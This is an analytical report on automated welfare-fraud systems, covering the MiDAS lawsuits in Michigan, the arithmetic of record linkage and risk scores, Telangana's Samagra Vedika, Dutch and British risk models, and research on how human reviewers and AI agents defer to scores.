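By then several claimants and the Sugar Law Center, a Detroit legal organization, had sued in federal court in *Zynda v. Arwood*. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the settlement. The agency agreed to make all reasonable attempts to contact claimants, to send fraud determinations by mail as well as email, and to obtain wage records that let it match pay to a particular week. It also agreed to revise its forms and not to collect while an appeal was pending. According to Lawson, it agreed as well to suspend collection under the automated system and review the fraud findings from the MiDAS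 period.

The agency said the agreement codified practices it had already adopted. Even so, the term on weekly wages addressed the main factual error in income spreading, and claimants could now hold the agency to it.

### Cahoo: when does the harm occur?

Cole, Mendyk, Patti Jo Cahoo and others sued officials and contractors for damages in 2017, arguing that the agency had taken their property without due process. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit let that claim proceed against the officials. The court accepted the allegations as true for the purpose of the appeal, including that a fraud finding immediately ended people's benefits. It held that any reasonable official would have known that ending benefits without prior notice and a hearing was unlawful, and that using new technology did not excuse the officials. It dismissed claims that they had denied the plaintiffs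 equal treatment and made unreasonable seizures.

Lawson then refused to let the case proceed as a class action, because it would depend on what notice each person had received. He also dismissed several officials from the case. These rulings left four plaintiffs with claims against Moffett-Massey and Geskey over the wording of the questionnaires and notices.

In June 2023 the appeals court ruled, two to one, that both officials had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Chief Judge Sutton reasoned that the evidence had changed the case, because none of the four had lost benefits she was still receiving. Each had received a fraud finding about a past period, with 30 days to protest and several levels of appeal, and had lost money only months or years later. No precedent clearly established that notices like these were inadequate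 in that situation, so the majority did not decide whether the notices were constitutional.

Batchelder thought the harm occurred when MiDAS issued the determination, because the determination disqualified the claimant from benefits and imposed the debt. On that view, the questionnaire was the only process anyone received before the harm, and the appeals came too late to count. She would have let a jury decide whether the questionnaire was adequate and whether the two officials were responsible for it.

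Sutton is right about when people lost money, but the delay protected only those who knew about the finding against them. Cole says she learned of hers more than a year after her deadline to appeal. Sutton replied that the court could not hold the two supervisors liable for how the agency delivered its notices, because the parties had offered no evidence linking the supervisors to it.

Sutton criticized MiDAS in the ruling, writing that it made no sense to "empower a computer program to make fraud findings" that depend on a person's intent, or to use income spreading. He added that he would have reached the same result if staff had carried out every step by hand. Claims against FAST and CSG were still pending at the time.

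### Bauserman and the money

Claimants did better in the state courts. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which began in 2015, they sued the agency itself, and the Michigan Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead (*Michigan residents falsely accused of jobless fraud can sue, Supreme Court says*, Detroit Free Press, 2019). The parties settled for $20 million, and the state's Court of Claims approved the deal in January 2024. The settlement covered about 3,000 people, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, or an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

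That group is small compared with the about 44,000 findings that the agency reversed. One reason may be that the agency had often collected nothing. In its May 2017 count, it owed refunds in only 13 percent of the reversed cases. By that August it was refunding more than $20.8 million, separately from the later settlement. Those refunds returned the money the agency had taken but did not compensate people for the consequences. Carr describes people who lost homes and cars, or who still fail credit checks.

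### How Michigan decides fraud now

The agency says that since August 2015 only trained staff have decided whether a claimant committed fraud. A spokeswoman told Northern Express in 2016 that staff request information from both the employer and the claimant before deciding. David Blanchard, a lawyer then suing the state, said that human review had not removed the presumption of guilt.

Michigan later passed a law that forbids fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer has identified. Because of the word "solely", the law could still allow a finding if an employee confirms the discrepancy without learning much more about it. Many of the 9,900 reversed findings must have been made in roughly this way. The state also cut the maximum penalty from four times the overpayment to an amount equal to it, and reduced the agency's time limit for issuing a fraud finding from six years to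 three. In November 2023 the Department of Labor issued guidance that, according to Kohl, bars states from making determinations automatically without human review.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency kept using MiDAS after turning off its automatic fraud decisions. A later state audit, reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential, found that the agency relied extensively on the software to detect fraud and had programmed it incorrectly. By then the errors often favored the accused. The agency had set penalties too low about half the time and may have missed another $840 million. In *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023), the agency called its computer system antiquated and promised to replace it. The state hired Deloitte to build the new system for an estimated $78 million, and the agency's director hoped to have it running by 2025.

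The old fraud findings stayed in force after the process that produced them ended. Kohl wrote in April 2024 that the agency still treated a finding as final if the person had missed the 30-day deadline, even if she had never received the notice, and that it was still garnishing some people's wages. Because the 2017 review covered unappealed cases, the agency had presumably confirmed the findings against most of these people. But this was the same agency that had accused them, and anyone who had missed the deadline could not get a judge to hear the merits.

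## How reliable a probabilistic match or a risk score can be

Robodebt and MiDAS produced definite claims that a person owed a particular sum or had committed fraud. Many newer systems instead produce a probability that two records belong to the same person or that someone has been overpaid. How often an official would be right to believe such a result depends partly on facts the probability does not show, such as how many people the system searched and how few of them had done anything wrong.

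### Linking two records

Record linkage means deciding whether two records without a reliable shared identifier belong to the same person. Much record linkage software follows a method that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. The method compares two records field by field and uses two probabilities to decide how much each field counts. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees if the records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because clerks mistype and people change their names. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees if the records belong to different people.

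A field that agrees adds its match weight, log2(*m*/*u*), to the pair's total. A field that disagrees adds log2((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. Each extra point in the total doubles the odds that the records belong to one person.

Suppose an agency searches a file of ten million people for Ellen Marsh, who appears in it once, and finds a record with her surname and birth date.

| Field | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
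|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | 9.9 | −4.3 |
| Birth date | 0.98 | 0.00004 | 24,500 | 14.6 | −5.6 |

The two weights add up to about 24.5, so this agreement is about 23 million times more likely if the record is Marsh's than if it is a stranger's. But before the comparison, the odds that any particular record was hers were one to ten million. Multiplying those odds by 23 million gives odds of about 2.3 to 1 that this record is hers, or a probability near 70 percent.

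Counting records gives the same odds. Marsh's own record has a 0.93 chance of agreeing on both fields (0.95 × 0.98). A stranger's record agrees on both one time in 25 million, so ten million strangers' records produce 0.4 false matches on average. The odds that a matching record is Marsh's are therefore 0.93 to 0.4, or about 2.3 to 1. If first names were compared as a third field, with an *m* of 0.9 and a *u* of 0.005, a matching first name would raise those odds to about 420 to 1, and a different one would cut the probability that the record is Marsh's to 19 percent.

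The calculation assumes that Marsh is in the file. Benefit agencies often search files in which most claimants should not appear, such as a register of car owners. If only one claimant in five owns a car, the same agreement on surname and birth date gives a 32 percent probability that the record is Marsh's. Even if Marsh owned no car, there would be about one chance in three that somebody on a register of ten million shared both details.

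Fellegi and Sunter's method uses two thresholds. The software links pairs above the upper threshold, treats pairs below the lower as different people, and sends the rest to clerks. With thresholds of 30 and 20, Marsh's pair would go to a clerk. In her file, a weight of 30 corresponds to a probability of about 99 percent and a weight of 20 to a little under 10 percent. The agency sets the thresholds by deciding how many false links and missed links it will tolerate. With the same data, it can send fewer pairs to clerks only by tolerating more false links or more missed links.

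Adding the weights is valid only if the fields are independent. Among strangers, people who share Marsh's surname must not be more likely than others to share her birth date. In true pairs, an error in one field must not make an error in the other more likely. Twins break the first condition. The January 1 birthdays that officials often assign to refugees without birth records also break it if many of those refugees share a few surnames. If strangers named Marsh were twice as likely as other strangers to have her birth date, the 70 percent probability would drop to 54 percent.

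An agency also rarely knows which pairs truly match, so it has to estimate *m* and *u*. The most widely used programs, fastLink and Splink, estimate the weights from the files themselves, according to *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026). *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage via an extended MaCSim* (2020) criticizes an earlier analysis of linkage error for taking its weights from the true status of each pair, which is unavailable in a real linkage.

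### Whose names cause errors

A single *u* for surnames is an average over common and rare names. If one person in a hundred shared Marsh's surname, agreement on it and her birth date would give a match probability of only 19 percent. If one in 100,000 did, the probability would be above 99 percent. Some programs adjust for how common a name is. Those that don't will overstate the probability of a match for people from communities where many families share a few surnames.

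Programs can also make mistakes because they usually compare names by how similar their spelling is. Dasanaike notes that on one common scale, "Robert" and "Roberta" score 0.97 out of 1, while "Robert" and "Bob" score 0.50. In Dasanaike's simulations, string comparison worked despite typing errors and missing middle names, but failed when first and last names were swapped or the records used different scripts. People whose family name comes first, or whose name a clerk has transliterated, are more exposed to these failures.

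Missed links can harm people as much as false ones. In India's rural employment program, a worker's job card, national ID and bank account must all match before the worker receives wages. In *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025), a researcher says that many Adivasis, the country's indigenous people, have several names with alternate spellings, so a one-letter difference can shut them out.

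Tests of matching software have found that error rates differ between groups, though not in a consistent direction. *Through the Fairness Lens* (2023) compared matchers across several datasets and found that none was unfair on every dataset or by every measure. It also found that some matchers had small gaps between groups only because they were inaccurate for everyone. One of its examples pairs "LinLin Shen" with "Linlin phen," both in China, and those two entries alone don't show whether the second is a typing error or another person. *Fairness and Cost Constrained Privacy-Aware Record Linkage* (2022) gives two reasons why a learned matcher might do worse for a group such as women: their records may vary more, and the training data may include fewer of them. An agency therefore has to measure errors on its own records, separately for each group, rather than rely on a vendor's fairness test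 done elsewhere.

### Matching with language models

Language models can help with the spelling problem, because their training text uses "Bob" and "Robert" for the same people and contains many names in several scripts. Dasanaike's method, EnsembleLink, turns each record into a line of text. One search finds the 30 records closest in meaning, and another finds the 30 with the most similar sequences of letters. Four scoring methods then rank these candidates, and EnsembleLink gives more weight to the methods whose first choice agrees with the consensus more often.

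In the most relevant test, Dasanaike used 2,000 North Carolina voters who had changed address between 2023 and 2025. Each program had to find them among a million voters using only their names and birth years, and Dasanaike checked the matches against permanent voter numbers. In one version, he removed the correct record for a fifth of the voters, so any match for them would be false.

| Program | Links that were correct | Voters correctly found | Missing voters wrongly linked |
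|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleLink | 97.9% | 94.4% | 6.5% |
| fuzzylink (GPT-5.2 labels the pairs) | 99.6% | 94.4% | 1.0% |
| fastLink (Fellegi–Sunter) | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.8% |
| Splink (Fellegi–Sunter) | 97.3% | 93.4% | 8.8% |

The last column matters most for benefits, because someone who owns no car is missing from the car register. Suppose an agency checks a million claimants, of whom 5 percent own cars, and the rates from the test still hold. EnsembleLink would correctly link about 47,000 owners and wrongly link about 62,000 people who own no car, so fewer than half of its links would be right. About 73 percent of fastLink's links would be right, and about 83 percent of fuzzylink's. The figures in the first column look much better because four-fifths of the voters in the test were in the file.

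An agency could raise EnsembleLink's threshold and accept more missed links. But when Dasanaike gave the programs thresholds that required no labeled examples, the older ones kept their advantage over EnsembleLink only on this test. The fuzzylink figure also calls for some caution, because it amounts to about four wrong links among 400 missing voters and the language model had labeled pairs directly from the test data. Dasanaike considers it fairer to train fuzzylink on separate data, and that version did worse overall.

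Errors were far more common when the programs had to link names of people, organizations and places in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish to their English forms. When the correct entry was missing, EnsembleLink still made a link 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for fuzzylink and 88 percent for fastLink. This test was also harder because the lists included names alphabetically close to the right one and the programs had no birth years. Even a model that can read both scripts needs another fact, such as a birth year, to tell apart two people with the same name.

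### From a score to a wrong accusation

A risk score needs no second record, but its reliability depends on similar arithmetic. Suppose a model scores a million recipients, of whom 2 percent, or 20,000, are overpaid. It correctly flags 90 percent of them (18,000 people) and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 980,000 (49,000 people). Of the 67,000 people flagged, only 27 percent were overpaid. That percentage is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people for whom the suspected fact is true.

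The same model could truthfully be called "95 percent accurate," because it classifies 949,000 of the million people correctly. By the same measure, a model that flagged nobody would be 98 percent accurate.

The agency can improve the list by raising the score at which it flags people. It has no such control over the base rate. These invented cases all involve a million recipients:

| Base rate | Overpaid people caught | Others wrongly flagged | People flagged | Positive predictive value |
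|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 67,000 | 27% |
| 2%, higher threshold | 60% | 1% | 21,800 | 55% |
| 2%, highest threshold | 30% | 0.1% | 6,980 | 86% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 5% | 54,250 | 8% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 135,000 | 67% |

At the highest threshold most flags are right, but the model misses 14,000 of the 20,000 overpaid people. The last two rows show why a score that worked in one program may fail in another. If a model was tested on files that investigators already suspected, where perhaps one in ten was overpaid, a much larger share of its flags would be wrong when an agency ran it on everyone.

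### Calibration

A score can also come with a probability for each person. These probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the cases given a probability of 70 percent turn out to be true. Many models' initial probabilities are not calibrated. Dasanaike tested the calibration of models that infer a voter's race from a name, a different task from finding overpayments. In Florida, GPT-4o's probabilities were overconfident and differed from the true frequencies by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 3 points for a small classifier trained on a language model's labels.

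A risk score can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong for a particular group. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 recipients a 70 percent chance of having been overpaid, and 700 of them were. The model is calibrated for the thousand as a whole. But 600 of the 800 recipients with steady jobs were overpaid (75 percent), compared with 100 of the 200 who work irregular hours (50 percent). The agency would discover this only if it recorded who worked irregular hours and found out whether each recipient had actually been overpaid.

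With enough data, an agency can check a model's calibration in every group, but a calibrated model can still wrongly flag people in one group more often than in another. Suppose 4 percent of one group and 1 percent of another are overpaid, and in both groups the model catches 90 percent of overpaid people and 27 percent of its flags are right. The model must then flag about 10 percent of the correctly paid people in the first group but only about 2.5 percent in the second. Some researchers prefer equalized odds, a standard that requires the model to wrongly flag the same share of correctly paid people and miss the same share of overpaid people in each group. If an agency adopted that standard here, flags in the second group would be right less often than flags in the first. Unless the model makes no errors, the agency cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags, so it has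 to choose which inequality to accept.

### Putting a number on confidence

No rule sets a number for the "high degree of confidence" that a Data Integrity Board needs before it waives verification. The obvious measure is an error rate, but that could mean the share of records that are wrong or the share of hits that are false. Suppose an agency compares a million payment records with what recipients declared, and 1 percent of the records are wrong. Most of those 10,000 errors will produce hits. If another 20,000 recipients misreported, about a third of the hits will be false.

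The second rate measures how many people an agency would wrongly act against. A board could estimate it by having staff investigate a random sample of hits. If they checked 300 and found no errors, the board could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all hits were wrong. To estimate the error rate for a particular group, it would need a further 300 hits from that group. At 1 percent, a list of 30,000 hits would still include 300 false ones, and the board would have to decide whether that was too many.

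Such a standard is realistic for the payment data the waiver covers. A risk score can be wrong about Marsh even if every record behind it is correct, so cleaning the records would not raise a positive predictive value from 27 percent to 99 percent.

Probabilistic links fall between the two. A car register may be right about its owners 99.9 percent of the time, but if there is only a 70 percent chance that the entry is Marsh's, the claim that she owns the car is only about 70 percent certain. Nearly all of the risk comes from the link, so a board that assessed only the register would miss it.

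### Samagra Vedika

Telangana, a southern Indian state of more than 30 million people, used matching of this kind to help decide who could have a ration card, which entitles poor families to subsidized food. Its system, Samagra Vedika, combines up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's investigation with Al Jazeera, *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024). Posidex Technologies, a private company, developed the system for the Hyderabad police in 2016. The state piloted it for ration cards the same year and was using it for most welfare programs by 2018.

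A family cannot have a card if it owns a four-wheeled vehicle or a business, if a member has a regular job, or if its income is too high. Samagra Vedika searches the databases for records that match the family. If a close enough match shows that the family breaks one of these rules, the system marks the family ineligible. Officials still had to check documents in person, but they also had to consult the system, and they needed reasons and evidence to override its result.

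Amnesty International (2024) inferred how the matching probably works. The databases record names and addresses inconsistently, so the software also compares birth dates, phone numbers and fathers' names where it has them. It first discards pairs that clearly do not match, then scores the rest and groups the records that seem to belong to one person. Nobody outside the project knows the threshold for a match. Amnesty planned to run fabricated records through Posidex's general matching product, on which Samagra Vedika is based, but could not afford access.

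Developers often set such a threshold by deciding how much worse one kind of error is than the other. If cutting off an eligible family is nine times as bad as feeding an ineligible one, the system should flag a family only when the probability that it is ineligible exceeds 90 percent. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. Amnesty argued that a state that has to justify the system's cost through savings has an incentive to choose a threshold that flags more people.

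Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, lost her card in 2016. Officials took until 2021 to decide her application for renewal, then refused it because the system wrongly showed that her family owned a car. It had confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. "Syed" and "Ali" are common names in Hyderabad, so sharing them is weak evidence that two records belong to the same person. With help from a local charity, Bee traced the car's registration to its real owner. Officials accepted that the match was wrong but then told her that her income was too high, which the investigation found was untrue. In January 2024 she was still waiting for a card.

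Telangana canceled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. Samagra Vedika cannot account for all of these decisions, because the state did not begin piloting it until 2016. No published figure separates the system's decisions from the rest.

S. Q. Masood, an activist, challenged the cancellations in the state's High Court, which dismissed his case, and then in the Supreme Court of India. In *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana* (2022), an order of April 27, two Supreme Court judges directed the state to verify in the field every card it had canceled under directives that the central government issued in 2016. According to the petition, the state had canceled 1.9 million cards without giving the cardholders a hearing. The court also told the state's chief secretary to explain what field checks, if any, officials had made before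 canceling the cards. The order does not mention an algorithm, but The News Minute reported that the cancellations were based on one and that the court noted the use of 17 parameters.

The state received 491,899 applications for verification. By July 2022, the latest date with public figures, it had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent of those processed. Shrivastava (2024), in *How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part I)*, explains that the reporters had to work out the scale of the errors from jumbled data that the state had presented to courts and its assembly. Masood (2024), in South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, reports that the chief secretary told the court of about a million new applications. The two counts may refer to different dates.

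The figures do not quite support the investigation's conclusion that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5 percent of the cards. Three-quarters of the canceled cards led to no application in that count. Eligible people had more reason to apply, which would make the error rate among all canceled cards lower than 7.5 percent. On the other hand, some eligible families may never have heard about the checks, and Bee's case shows that officials could refuse someone again after admitting the first mistake. Some families' circumstances had also changed since 2016. The figures do show that the state had taken cards from thousands of families whom its own officials later found eligible, but not how many of those errors came from a false match and how many from old or incorrect records.

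The state's own accuracy figures measure other things. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in its IT department, said in a talk reported by The Reporters' Collective (2020) that he could produce a person's whole digital footprint with "about 96% accuracy." The government also said it attached a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5 percent of cases. In 2024 Ranjan told South First that the system filtered out up to 95 percent of spurious applications, compared with 84 percent before.

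If that last figure means that the system catches 95 percent of ineligible applicants, it doesn't show how many eligible applicants the system also rejects. The 5 percent figure has the same problem if "cases" means everyone the system checked. The model in the earlier example wrongly flagged 5 percent of correctly paid people, and nearly three-quarters of its flags were false. Telangana has not published the positive predictive value of its matches, and it refused the reporters' requests for the source code because Posidex had rights over it.

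Ranjan said that Al Jazeera had highlighted a single case and that officials checked personally when the system missed a genuine beneficiary. By then the state was using Samagra Vedika to screen applications for new ration cards. Masood asked the state to verify cases manually and to tell applicants when it rejected them.

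## Verifying a score: what can be checked and by whom

Suppose a model gives Ellen Marsh a risk score of 0.83, and a caseworker has to verify it before stopping her payment. If a bank match had flagged her, the caseworker could confirm the balance, whether Marsh could use the money and when she had it. The score gives the caseworker no such facts to check. Rerunning the model and checking its inputs would show only that the software gives the same answer again and that the agency had Marsh's age and address right.

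The city of Rotterdam used a model like this from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained and tested the model. The software ran each recipient through 500 decision trees, each a chain of up to nine questions, and combined the results into a score between 0 and 1. Age mattered most among the model's 315 inputs. Changing only a recipient's age could move the average score from 0.45 to about 0.56. The reporters also built profiles of a struggling mother, and the profile with the highest risk score had been in a relationship for two years and in financial difficulty for 500 days.

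A caseworker could confirm all of those details without learning whether the city had overpaid her, because none of them breaks a welfare rule. To find out, the caseworker would have to do a full investigation of her income, savings, household and address. The model did little to narrow the search, because its training data used one label for both deliberate fraud and honest mistakes.

Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, predicted an even vaguer label, whether a welfare application was "investigation worthy." The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports. A reviewer who agrees with such a model confirms that an application looks suspicious, but not that anything in it is wrong.

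Explanations help a little. Amsterdam chose a type of model that shows how much each input adds to a score. Suppose such a model shows that Marsh's score is high mainly because she recently moved. The caseworker then knows to ask who else lives at the new address, but the move does not by itself establish an overpayment. The explanation is more useful if the main input is itself a claim about her, such as wages that an employer reported and she did not. The caseworker can then verify the wages as the 1988 Act describes and ignore the score.

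### Checks that reuse the model's data

A check is independent only if its result could differ from the model's, which is unlikely when both use the same file. Rotterdam's inputs included caseworkers' subjective assessments of recipients, even comments on their appearance. If a caseworker once wrote that Marsh seemed evasive, the remark could raise her score, and an investigator who then read it in her file would take it as confirmation. Michigan's investigators had a similar problem when they opened files that already contained averaged wages.

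The Dutch tax authority gave its reviewers even less information. From 2013 it used a learned model to select childcare benefit claims for manual review. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor and that officials reviewing high-scoring claims were not told why those claims had scored high. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud in those years, though Lighthouse Reports notes that it is still unclear how large a role the model played, since officials also selected parents in other ways. An official who knows only that a claim scored high can either search the whole file for a fault or accept the score without checking it.

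### How reviewers respond to a score

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as when a caseworker cuts Marsh's payment because of a mistaken score. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Researchers have measured both in many settings, and their results conflict more than warnings about automation bias suggest.

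Some of the worst results concern hard cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 low-confidence items. An AI model had answered 46 of them correctly and 76 incorrectly. Showing people the model's two leading answers made them much more accurate on the 46 but produced no meaningful gain on the 76, where they adopted the wrong answers more often than not. This is discouraging for agencies that automate the easy cases and send the doubtful ones to staff, as record linkage software does with pairs that score between its two thresholds.

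People can also defer to a recommendation without their accuracy changing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that participants who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than those who did not, although both groups performed equally well. If "yes" means that a claimant was overpaid, reviewers who say it more readily will catch more real overpayments but also falsely accuse more people. Their overall accuracy may not change, so an agency that tracks only accuracy could miss the additional false accusations.

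Other experiments found people more inclined to ignore advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9 percent of trials, while cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice, and the cadets were no more willing than the public to take correct advice.

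*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studies a task closer to a welfare office's work. Reviewers decided whether cases met a list of requirements for a default judgment, which is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers working alone did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement. With its help, they relied on some of its incorrect recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes.

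The nature of the task may explain some of the disagreement. A reviewer who has a specific requirement and the papers in front of her can check whether the assistant is right. In its survey of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A risk score of 0.83 is harder to check than a bank balance, so experiments on well-defined tasks probably make human review of risk scores look safer than it is.

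Professionals in real institutions seem to defer to scores less than the laboratory results would suggest. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models that were about equally accurate overall but put more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Admissions officers saw a score from one of the models, chosen at random. Showing officers the more favorable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed widely.

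That result is reassuring about arbitrary differences between models, but it could mean either that the officers weighed the score sensibly against essays and recommendation letters or that they paid it little attention. Every applicant had a score, so the experiment cannot show what difference having one makes. The officers also had much evidence that the models lacked, and a fraud investigator may not have such evidence until she looks for it.

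The earlier research that Lee and colleagues review is mixed. Child-welfare hotline workers were less likely to follow a score when it was displayed incorrectly, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. But in an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. Judges' habits may also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study of Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits.

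A reviewer who is willing to disagree with scores may do so more readily for some groups than for others. Kentucky's bail reform gave judges a recommended default based on a risk score. According to research that Lee and colleagues cite, judges overrode that default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. A caseworker might distrust scores only for people like herself, and she would look properly independent if her agency counted only how often she disagreed. To detect the pattern, the agency would have to compare her overrides between groups.

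### Using a score only to choose cases

The usual reply to these difficulties is that nobody needs to verify a score, because an agency can use it to decide whom to investigate and then base any decision on the facts the investigator finds. Caseworkers in the District of Columbia used an error-prone score this way in the 1970s. If an investigator discovers that Marsh has an undeclared job, confirms the dates and wages with her employer and asks her about them, it hardly matters whether a model, an anonymous tip or chance led the investigator to her file.

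The best evidence for this approach comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) ran a randomized trial covering 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers had to decide within minutes which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could choose to consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. They consulted it in at least 73 percent of decisions.

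Children in the group with scores later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The workers did not simply investigate the highest-scoring children. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to search through a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. They also investigated low-scoring Black children less often than teams without the score did, though Black children made up only 4 percent of the sample.

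The trial shows that a score can help people choose cases better when they have information the model lacks. It is weaker evidence about welfare fraud. A child-protection investigation may rescue a child in the family investigated, whereas a fraud investigation does little for a recipient whose payments are correct. The trial also did not test whether the investigators who visited the families reached accurate conclusions.

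Being selected for investigation can itself be a burden. Some of the people whom Rotterdam's model flagged only had to hand over bank statements, but others had investigators in their homes, reportedly sifting through laundry and counting toothbrushes to see who lived there. In Amsterdam, investigators could demand bank statements, summon an applicant to a meeting or visit her home. The agency may end up taking no action against the person it investigated, in which case the 1988 Act would not have required anyone to verify anything before investigating her.

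Since 2020, Britain's welfare ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), has sent local councils a monthly risk score for every housing benefit claim. According to DWP's *Appendix A* (2021), the score reflects the probability that a claimant's entitlement will change. DWP calculated the scores from claimants' age, gender, savings, tenancy and number of dependents, among other things. It marked the 400,000 highest-scoring claims as priorities.

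Before the national launch, a pilot found that 64 percent of high-risk claims were being paid the wrong amount. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that after the launch the share was 37 percent in 2020–21, 34 percent in 2021–22 and 37 percent in 2022–23. Over those three years, councils reviewed more than 200,000 people whose claims were correct.

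In 2021–22, the reviews saved £2.71 for each pound spent on them, so DWP could fairly answer that they paid for themselves. The checks that saved nothing cost about £4.4 million that year, or roughly £22 per person wrongly flagged. That is close to the £21.43 that DWP originally allowed for a council's work on one review, so the £4.4 million seems to leave out any costs to claimants.

Being selected can also lead directly to an adverse action. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy*, a notice to residents about reviews in 2026–27, says that selection does not mean they are under suspicion, but that the council will suspend the claim of anyone who does not complete the review within a month. Even if the score may only have been used to choose whom to review, a pensioner who misses the deadline because she is in the hospital could have her claim suspended without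 anyone finding anything wrong with it.

If a claimant does not supply the information and the council suspends and then ends her claim, DWP lets the council record a successful review with a decrease in benefit. The Guardian's figures do not show how many of the "wrong" claims ended this way. If many did, the model was right less than 37 percent of the time. Robodebt and MiDAS also led to findings against people who did not respond, but here the missing responses could make the model look more accurate.

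Investigators may search harder when they believe a recipient has committed fraud, and welfare rules are complicated enough that a hard search often turns something up. When Rotterdam investigated people chosen at random, it found some irregularity in about 21 percent of cases. An investigator examining a flagged recipient therefore has about a one in five chance of finding something even if the score is worthless.

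The city's own evaluation found the model only 50 percent better than random selection. If that means flagged recipients had irregularities 1.5 times as often as randomly chosen ones, about 32 of every 100 flagged recipients would have had one, compared with about 21 of every 100 chosen at random. The model would have found about 11 more cases than random selection, and 68 people would have gone through an investigation that found nothing. Someone who saw only the 32 cases could easily overestimate the model's ability to detect fraud.

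The way an agency rewards its staff can strengthen their expectations. DWP rates each council by dividing the benefit reductions it achieved by the reductions the department's model predicted. Increases do not count toward the rating, though DWP says reviews are likely to find them too. A council that finds its pensioners are receiving the right amount will therefore do badly on this measure. This gives council staff a reason to agree with the model's predictions, though it doesn't prove that they have cut payments wrongly.

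By 2025 the British score had little effect on who was reviewed. Most working-age claimants had moved to another benefit, and DWP told councils in its *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative for the financial year ending March 2026* (2025) that they no longer had to review claims in order of score. It funded 368,104 reviews at £26.44 each, enough to cover nearly every standard pension-age claim. Reviewing everyone removes the suspicion attached to being selected, but it also exposes many more people with correct claims to the threat of suspension.

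Amsterdam tested its model more carefully than either Rotterdam or DWP and still could not make the approach work. Its first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly select people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city reweighted the training data, which removed most of that gap, and used the new version on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. During those months, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city had hoped to open fewer investigations and find more errors in each, but the model led to more investigations, with about the same chance of finding a problem as before. The city dropped the model that November.

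The reply therefore works only if an investigator finds a specific fact and confirms it with a source the model did not use, and if nobody loses a payment merely for being on the list. Agencies do not always meet these conditions. Even when they do, a model that barely improves on chance exposes many people to investigation with little benefit.

### AI agents as checkers

An understaffed agency could give verification to an AI agent, which could read a file, write to an employer and compare the reply with the claim. The 1988 Act's current wording might allow this, although the committee behind it wanted human involvement. There is little direct evidence about how well agents would do this in a benefits office.

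The nearest evidence concerns software security. *Trusting the Tool* studied whether language models that use a scanning program to check code for vulnerabilities rely too much on its assurances. It found that the models do not treat all of the tool's evidence alike, which its title calls "asymmetric deference." It also tested remedies borrowed from research on people, such as having the model commit to a judgment before seeing the tool's. An agent that receives Marsh's file with the score on the first page might need the same precaution as a caseworker.

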